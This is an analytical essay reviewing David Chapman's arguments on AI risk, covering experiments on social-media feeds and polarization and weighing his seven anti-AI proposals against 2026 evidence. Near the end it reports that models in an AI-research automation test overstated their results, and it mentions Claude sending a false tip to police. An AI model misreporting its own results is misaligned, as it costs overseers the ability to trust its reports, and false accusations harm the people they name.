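A much longer test than Piccardi's found an effect in the same direction. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) assigned desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit to one of five alternative rankings or to a control group during the 2024 election. The organizers' announcement, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, reports that the new rankings reduced polarization in the six-month experiment. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 5,294 still had it on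 10 January.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues found no increase in hostility when they switched on X's ranking for users in the summer of 2023. Milli's and Piccardi's results would predict an increase, since together they suggest that X's ranking adds hostile posts and that hostile posts make people colder. Gauthier's team paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on changed a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization by −0.004 SD, which is practically nothing.

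The results may be compatible. Piccardi and colleagues singled out the most hostile posts, while X's algorithm changes many things at once, including adding entertainment. We can't infer the effect of a real recommender system from an experiment that isolates the most hostile posts.

X's algorithm did change opinions. People who switched to it moved 0.12 SD (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) in a conservative direction on an index of views about policy priorities and current events, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. People who switched away from it didn't move back. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they still see after switching to a chronological feed. The two groups of users may also differ in ways that nobody measured.

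This asymmetry weakens the 2020 null results. Guess and colleagues tested what happens when long-standing users lose the algorithm, but those users may already have chosen which accounts to follow under its influence. Hodler's employer, the University of St.Gallen, adds in *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions about current issues. However, Gauthier and colleagues found persuasion in one direction, which is a different danger from the mutual hostility Chapman describes. It would worry people who fear how a platform's owner could use it.

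### What changing one person's feed can't detect

All these experiments change the feeds of individuals and leave the rest of society alone. Here is a simple model of why that matters:

hostility = *a* × (own feed) + *b* × (everyone's feeds) + other causes

"Own feed" is the amount of hostile material the recommender system adds to one person's feed, and "everyone's feeds" is the average amount it adds to feeds across the country. The number *b* covers what reaches people indirectly, through politicians, publishers and friends who have adapted to the system. For example, a politician who has learned to write angry posts also gives angry speeches on television.

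An experiment compares two groups of people who see different feeds but live in the same country. The *b* term is the same for both groups, so it cancels out when the researchers subtract one average from the other, leaving only *a*. Chapman's claim is mostly about *b*. Milli and colleagues note the same limitation in the chronological-feed test, which couldn't capture changes in what people write. David Garcia, a professor at the University of Konstanz, objected that the Meta experiments tested individuals although polarization is "a collective phenomenon", as Ingram reports in *Meta let researchers study whether it stokes polarization. The results were polarizing*.

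In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Tom Cunningham, an economist who has worked at Facebook and Twitter, puts the effect in three of the Meta experiments at less than 0.03 standard deviations (SD), while affective polarization in the United States grew by 1.1 SD over 40 years. He makes rough allowances for the experiments' short duration and for the friends and family whose feeds didn't change, and guesses that the total effect of social media is 10 or 20 times larger than what such experiments measure. That would make it at most 0.3 to 0.6 SD, or about a quarter to a half of the growth. He also calls the results consistent with social media having caused all of the growth, but the total effect would then have to be about 37 times larger than the measured one.

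Pointing to *b* is a legitimate defence of Chapman. But if null results don't count against him because they measure only *a*, then Piccardi's positive result doesn't count for much in his favour either. The experiments also don't show that *b* is large. It could even be negative, if politicians who copy the style of the feeds put voters off.

Researchers can change everyone's feed at once by simulating the users. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a social network of 500 simulated users. Each had a profile based on a real survey respondent, and a language model determined what that user posted and reposted and whom they followed. In the basic version, half of each user's timeline came from followed accounts and half from popular posts by strangers. About 92 per cent of ties formed between users of the same party (an average score of −0.84 on an index of ties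 between groups). More partisan users also had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11).

The researchers then replaced the popular posts with the most recent ones, removing engagement from the ranking. Attention became much more equal, with the most-followed user averaging 56 followers instead of 203. But users remained just as segregated, and the link between extremity and influence grew stronger. A ranking that favoured empathetic and well-reasoned posts did better, but about 87 per cent of ties were still within a group.

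The simulation suggests that people who can choose whom to follow and what to repost will produce much of the familiar pattern without a recommender system. But it is weak evidence about hostility, because it measured who followed whom and not how users felt about each other. The language model had also learned how partisans behave from human writing, presumably including some from the years when engagement-based feeds were widespread, so its simulated users may have reproduced the effects of recommender systems even though their network had none.

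### The sceptics' best case

Cunningham doubts that social media explains most of American polarization, for reasons that don't depend on the experiments. Polarization had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, and much of the growth since 2014 has been among people without internet access. Cable television and talk radio still spread a lot of partisan talk. Affective polarization hasn't risen similarly in other countries.

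Chapman could explain the hostility of people offline by noting that they watch politicians and television hosts who have adapted to the feeds, as *b* describes. The early growth in polarization shows only that it has other causes as well.

The comparison between countries is harder to answer. The same few companies run much the same software across most of the world, so if that software were a powerful cause of hostility by itself, hostility should have risen almost everywhere. Feeds may be dangerous only in countries with two large parties and partisan television. In that case they make an existing conflict worse, and Chapman's disaster is a risk for those countries, not a general result of the technology.

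The experiments also partly support the sceptics. When Nyhan and colleagues showed people fewer like-minded posts, those people became more likely to engage with the ones they still saw. Politics made up only about 7 per cent of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020. The evidence as a whole suggests that feeds probably add something to political hostility in the United States but are unlikely to be its main cause.

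### From colder feelings to broken institutions

Even a large effect on hostility would be weak evidence for the institutional collapse Chapman describes. A two-degree shift on a thermometer is a change in survey answers. Nobody knows how hostile voters would have to become before a legislature couldn't pass a budget or residents ignored a health department during an outbreak. Americans still hold elections and pay taxes even after the 1.1 SD rise that Cunningham cites, which is far larger than any effect in these experiments.

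A few of the 2020 experiments measured attitudes related to institutions. Iyer reports that removing reshared posts had no detectable effect on confidence in political institutions, belief that the election was legitimate or support for political violence. Nyhan and colleagues found no change in respect for election norms. These results count against Chapman, but these experiments too measure only *a*, and they cover people's opinions of institutions rather than how well the institutions work.

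To measure *b*, a platform would have to change its ranking for whole regions, chosen at random, for a year or more. If Chapman is right, local politicians and newspapers in the regions with calmer feeds should become less hostile, and so should residents who never use the platform. Those residents would provide the cleanest test, since the experiment wouldn't change their own feeds. National politicians write for the whole country, so a regional experiment would miss any effect on them. Comparing countries would include them, but there are few countries and they differ in many other ways.

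Researchers would also need companies to announce ranking changes in advance, rather than learning of them afterwards, as happened with 63 changes. Studies should include new users, who haven't yet chosen which accounts to follow under the algorithm's influence. They should also measure institutional outcomes, such as whether budgets pass on time, whether losing candidates concede and how many people accept a vaccine. If a calmer feed made people friendlier to their opponents but improved none of these outcomes after several years, researchers should reject the link Chapman draws between hostility and collapse.

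## The seven proposals for limiting AI, and how they have fared

Chapman argues that an AI apocalypse is possible, so people should try to avert it without waiting for proof that feeds break institutions. He devotes a chapter to practical steps, with advice for the general public, computer professionals, AI ethics and safety organizations, funders and governments (Fluidity, *Practical Actions You Can Take Against AI Risks, and, End Digital Surveillance*, 2023). Better privacy and security would be worth having even if he is wrong about the apocalypse, but the case for the proposals aimed at AI itself depends much more on his being right.

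### End digital surveillance

Chapman wants to eliminate the databases of personal information that companies build by watching people online. Feeds need this information to choose the posts most likely to provoke each person. As an invented example, suppose that one post has a 0.10 chance of provoking Ann into commenting and a 0.01 chance of provoking Ben, and that another post has the reverse chances. A company with records on both people can show each of them the more provoking post and average 0.10 comments per view. Without records it has to guess, so its average falls by nearly half, to 0.055, and Ann and Ben see the post more likely to provoke them only half as often.

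Chapman thinks both technical and political approaches could work. Individuals can install an ad blocker, which the FBI recommends as protection against criminals, and can lobby through privacy groups. Governments can restrict what data companies collect.

Chapman's example of government action is the lawsuit that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, filed in August 2022 against Kochava, a data broker in Idaho. Fortune's *Data brokers invade Americans' privacy* (2022) reported that the FTC accused Kochava of selling data that tracked people's precise movements through their phones. Buyers could use it to work out where tens of millions of people lived and who had visited a medical office or a domestic violence shelter. A federal judge dismissed the first complaint in May 2023 because the FTC hadn't shown that harm was likely enough, then let an amended one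 go ahead in February 2024, a year and a half after the FTC sued.

The FTC got a quicker result from another broker, Outlogic. The Conversation reported that Outlogic agreed in a settlement to destroy its location data and to stop using such data to find out who visits sensitive places.

The legal theory behind the Kochava case could apply to many companies besides that one broker. AdExchanger's *The FTC’s Broad Definition Of Sensitive Data* explained that, in the FTC's view, a company might break the law simply by selling or sharing information that a third party can use to identify someone. But the agency's view can change with the government, and Privacy + Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026) notes that the FTC has withdrawn much of the guidance it published under President Biden. It also cites the agency's count of more than 90 data security cases, but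 those concern how well companies protect the data they have collected, while Chapman wants them not to collect it.

A statute would last longer. Schneier (2026), in *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, suggests that Congress give Americans rights over their personal data, as the EU has done for Europeans, and set up an agency to enforce them. That would fall well short of Chapman's goal, since Europeans still scroll through personalized feeds. Platforms personalize feeds mostly from what people do on them, rather than from the location records that brokers like Kochava sell. A government would have to ban personalized ranking to stop this, or at least require companies to get users' consent, which many would give.

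People are also handing over new kinds of data. Someone may well tell a chatbot things about their illness or marriage that they would never put on a form. Meta uses conversations with its chatbots for advertising, and users can't opt out. EPIC, an American privacy group, has asked the FTC to suspend the practice.

The proposal does less against general-purpose models, the AI that has advanced most since 2023. These models learned most of their skills from books, websites and computer code, so ending all surveillance in 2023 would have weakened the feeds but barely slowed the models.

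### Develop and mandate intrinsic cybersecurity

To keep AI from breaking into computers, Chapman asks programmers to build systems that are secure by design and governments to require it. He says security is weak today because software makers have little incentive to improve it. A company that sells flawed software rarely pays for the break-ins that follow. Of the seven proposals, this one best fits his advice to guard against specific powers, since a secure hospital network keeps out both criminals and rogue AI.

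Securing computer systems is expensive. Hospitals and power companies run on old software they can't quickly replace, and an attacker can still trick an employee into granting access. The most thorough method is to prove mathematically that a program has no flaws of a given kind, but for decades this took experts so long that few companies tried it.

AI may now make such proofs easier to produce. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, turned the classification of finite simple groups into a proof that a computer can check. The human version runs to about 15,000 pages, and the agents took 24 days. Proving things about messy commercial software is a different job, but it draws on the same skill. Chapman's most practical proposal may therefore depend on AI, which he wants people to avoid.

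### Mistrust machine learning

In *Gradient Dissent*, Chapman argues that neural networks are "unfixably unreliable" and inherently limited. He wants users to avoid them, governments to regulate them and engineers to replace them.

Much of his evidence comes from image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. He suggested in 2016 that they probably "cheat" by relying on colour and texture. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* describes how Robert Geirhos, Matthias Bethge and colleagues tested this directly. They made hundreds of pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People nearly always answered "cat", while four classifiers tended to answer "elephant".

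Fluidity's notes also list a paper showing that a classifier can do surprisingly well by looking at small patches of a picture while ignoring how they fit together. Chapman concludes that these networks are powerful because they check for a vast number of simple, shallow patterns at once. This makes them unreliable, because a shortcut that works on the training pictures can fail when the world looks different from them, and nobody has a list of the shortcuts. The Register's *Object-recognition AI* (2019) explained that the software breaks down when someone removes or distorts the texture.

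The same research casts doubt on the word "unfixably". Geirhos and colleagues also repainted the training pictures in random artistic styles, so that texture no longer indicated the right answer. Training on the repainted pictures raised the share of one network's decisions that were based on shape from 22 to 81 per cent. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), Dehghani and colleagues reported 87 per cent for a very large network, compared with about 96 per cent for people. A network that has lost one shortcut may still have others that nobody has measured.

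Classifiers have another weakness, which is that tiny, deliberate changes to a picture can make them give absurd answers. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a remedy by Aleksander Madry and colleagues. Ordinary training adjusts the network to make its average error on the training pictures small. Madry's version solves a harder problem:

minimize over θ the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

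Here θ is the network's adjustable numbers, x is a picture, y is its correct label, L is the size of the error, and δ is a change to the picture, limited to a fixed size. The inner step searches for the change that increases the error most, and the outer step adjusts the network to reduce that error. This makes the classifier more robust, but only against the kind of change its designers thought of.

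In 2023 Chapman could fairly say that neural networks were unreliable in ways nobody fully understood. But his claim that they are inherently limited has held up poorly. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 right. Several of its answers had first looked wrong because the human solutions contained mistakes.

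A good checker can make an unreliable system very useful, so AI's high capability doesn't show that it is reliable. Suppose that only one in 100 of a model's attempted proofs is correct. If a program can check each attempt without error, the model will need 100 attempts on average, and the user will never see the failures. Mathematics and much of programming allow such checking, which helps explain the gap that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Nothing comparable checked the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police. Chapman's advice is still good for tasks where nobody can check the answer before acting on it, but it is much too broad as a rule for the whole technology.

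### Fight dangerous AI with science and engineering

As an alternative to mistrusting AI, Chapman proposes understanding it. He wants researchers to work out what a network computes while it does a particular task, and funders to pay for this neglected work. He complains that most AI research varies a system until its scores improve, without testing a hypothesis that matters to users. An engineer who knew which patterns a classifier relied on could predict when it would fail and avoid using it in those cases. The texture experiments show that such knowledge is possible, at least for image classifiers.

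Better understanding can also make AI more powerful, as Chapman recognizes. He sketches a different design for text generators that could make them cheaper and more reliable, then asks whether that would be good or bad. A reliable text generator is safer for someone who wants medical information, but also more useful to a propagandist. Such research reduces risk only if people use it to decide where AI shouldn't be used, and a company that has just made its product more reliable will want to sell it more widely.

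### Spurn artificial ideology

This proposal is for individuals and their workplaces. Chapman warns that feeds produce viral belief systems, which may cause social collapse unless people confront them directly. He tells readers they can resist. One model in Fluidity's notes is Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company that told its staff in 2020 to keep political causes unrelated to its business out of the workplace.

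A belief system reaches fewer people when someone stops passing it on. But someone who gives up political quarrels online is still governed by politicians who haven't, and the people most willing to withdraw are probably the least hostile. A critic in the discussion chavenet started on MetaFilter thought the idea would appeal to "a certain type of nerd" who likes to feel above politics. That is unkind and slightly unfair, since Chapman writes near the end of the book that no realistic approach to AI can avoid questions of power. His proposals on surveillance and cybersecurity need new laws, and people who want new laws have to organize, recruit and argue. He needs readers who can campaign hard without coming to hate their opponents, which is difficult on social media.

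### Recognize that AI is probably net harmful

Chapman thinks existing and near-future AI does more harm than good, even leaving aside the longer-term risks. He says we should shut it down rather than hope to make it safe. A reader on an AI safety forum doubted that governments could agree to do this, because each country or company has a reason to continue as long as the others do.

The best-measured benefit comes from driverless cars. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that, in Waymo's own comparison covering more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. The cars do make some mistakes that a human driver would hardly ever make. California barred them from freeways the same month, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around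 highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt.

About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If driverless cars cut deaths by as much as they cut injury crashes, which is a large assumption, replacing every human driver would save about 33,000 lives a year. AI would cancel that benefit if it added about one in 300 to the yearly probability of a disaster that killed ten million people. Nobody can measure a probability that small, and Chapman doesn't try, so both his "probably" and the opposing claim that the benefits obviously outweigh the risks are guesses.

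Evidence on AI tutors is mixed. Google DeepMind, in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...* (June 2026), found that eight weeks of teacher-led work with its Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 SD, more than a year of typical progress, with the largest gains among stronger students. Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (August 2026) found that pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools seldom used the AI tutor in Khan Academy's lessons, and that the small gains were similar to those from the lessons without it. Liu and colleagues, in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (October 2026), compared sections of the same university course and found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD. The teacher's role may explain some of the difference in results, though the countries, pupils and software differed too.

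A government can ban one AI product, such as a car, a tutor or a feed, and keep the others. *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI* (Schneier, 2025) recommends roughly this approach, with scientists documenting and resisting harmful uses while building good ones. A single overall verdict on "AI" makes sense only if the choice is between all of it and none of it.

Chapman accepts that faster progress, in medicine for example, is a decent motive for building more powerful AI, but replies that such progress may not require AI. He would remove institutional obstacles for scientists, study what exceptional scientists do differently, and encourage the rare communities that produce many breakthroughs. Where AI does help, he expects narrow systems built for particular technical tasks to be enough. Keep The Future Human similarly argues that AI tools can provide almost everything people want without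 artificial general intelligence.

Recent results in mathematics count against Chapman's view. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By July, someone using Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), called it extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Fable is a general-purpose model, so its result also counts against the idea that narrow systems are enough. Better-run human institutions might have solved these problems eventually, but mathematicians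 had already had a long time to try.

Mathematicians don't have to wait for experiments, though, and Chapman's main argument rests on his doubt, in "Limits to experimental induction", that AI can speed experiments up. Research on AI itself should be the easiest case for his opponents, because the experiments run on computers. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) describes a test in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method.

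This only partly supports Chapman. The models had to devise the method themselves, and AI can speed up research without being able to do that. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports that agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, although the researchers who posed the questions rejected the results. A scientist with good ideas and such an assistant could run many more experiments, at least in software.

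### Create a negative public image for AI

Fluidity's *AI Is Net Harmful, and, A Negative Public Image For AI* (2024) gives the reasoning behind the last proposal. The advertising industry pays for most AI research, and may do so mainly to look good and offset the obvious harm it does. If critics made AI look bad, the industry would have no reason to pay.

Chapman's account of why the companies studied AI was doubtful even in 2023. By his own description, Mooglebook makes its money from recommender systems, so the companies had a good commercial reason to study AI. His theory fits their more academic laboratories better. It never fitted Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, which mostly sells software and computing services.

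It fits the industry of 2026 even less. On 19 November, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in what the Associated Press called the biggest share offering ever (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026). The buyers wanted a return, not to repair an advertising company's reputation. One offering doesn't show who pays for most AI research, but it shows that a leading developer can raise enormous sums from investors who expect AI to be profitable.

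Advertising has meanwhile become a way to earn money from AI. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test adverts in the free and $8-a-month versions of ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI's New Business Model* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* attributes the pressure to advertise to the fact that the systems are very expensive and most users don't pay. This should worry Chapman more than corporate vanity does, because a company that funds its chatbot through advertising has the same reason as a social media company to keep people using its product.

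AI has acquired a bad public image, mostly without the help of Chapman's readers. An AI leader quoted by Willison (2026) agrees that the public views AI negatively and attributes this to a decades-old distrust of companies and governments. Companies care about their image to some degree. Mother Jones (2026) describes a Claude advert that shows people climbing and dancing, and almost no computers. In April, Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) warned that the labs might regret neglecting the backlash once they went public. Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45 per cent above it.

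Public dislike has had more effect on where data centres can be built. A company can raise $81 billion from investors who don't mind its reputation, but it still needs land and electricity from communities that dislike it. On 3 November, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states (*Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, Political Wire, November 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Krugman, in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, cites a poll in which 57 per cent of Americans would oppose a data centre in their neighbourhood and 14 per cent would support one.

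Chapman was therefore right that a bad image could hold AI back, though he was wrong about how. The voters also had different reasons from his. Opponents of the data centres talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution, and a company can answer much of that by promising to pay for its own power, without changing any feed. If one town refuses a data centre, the company may also just build it in another, and the same data centre can serve a feed, a tutor and a mathematician.

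The book also has a more precise version of the proposal. According to the forum reviewer, Chapman suggests treating AI-generated content as a consumer hazard, with legal and social penalties like those for putting carcinogens in a product. The reviewer liked this because consumer protection is an established field with past successes, and because people without AI training can do the work.
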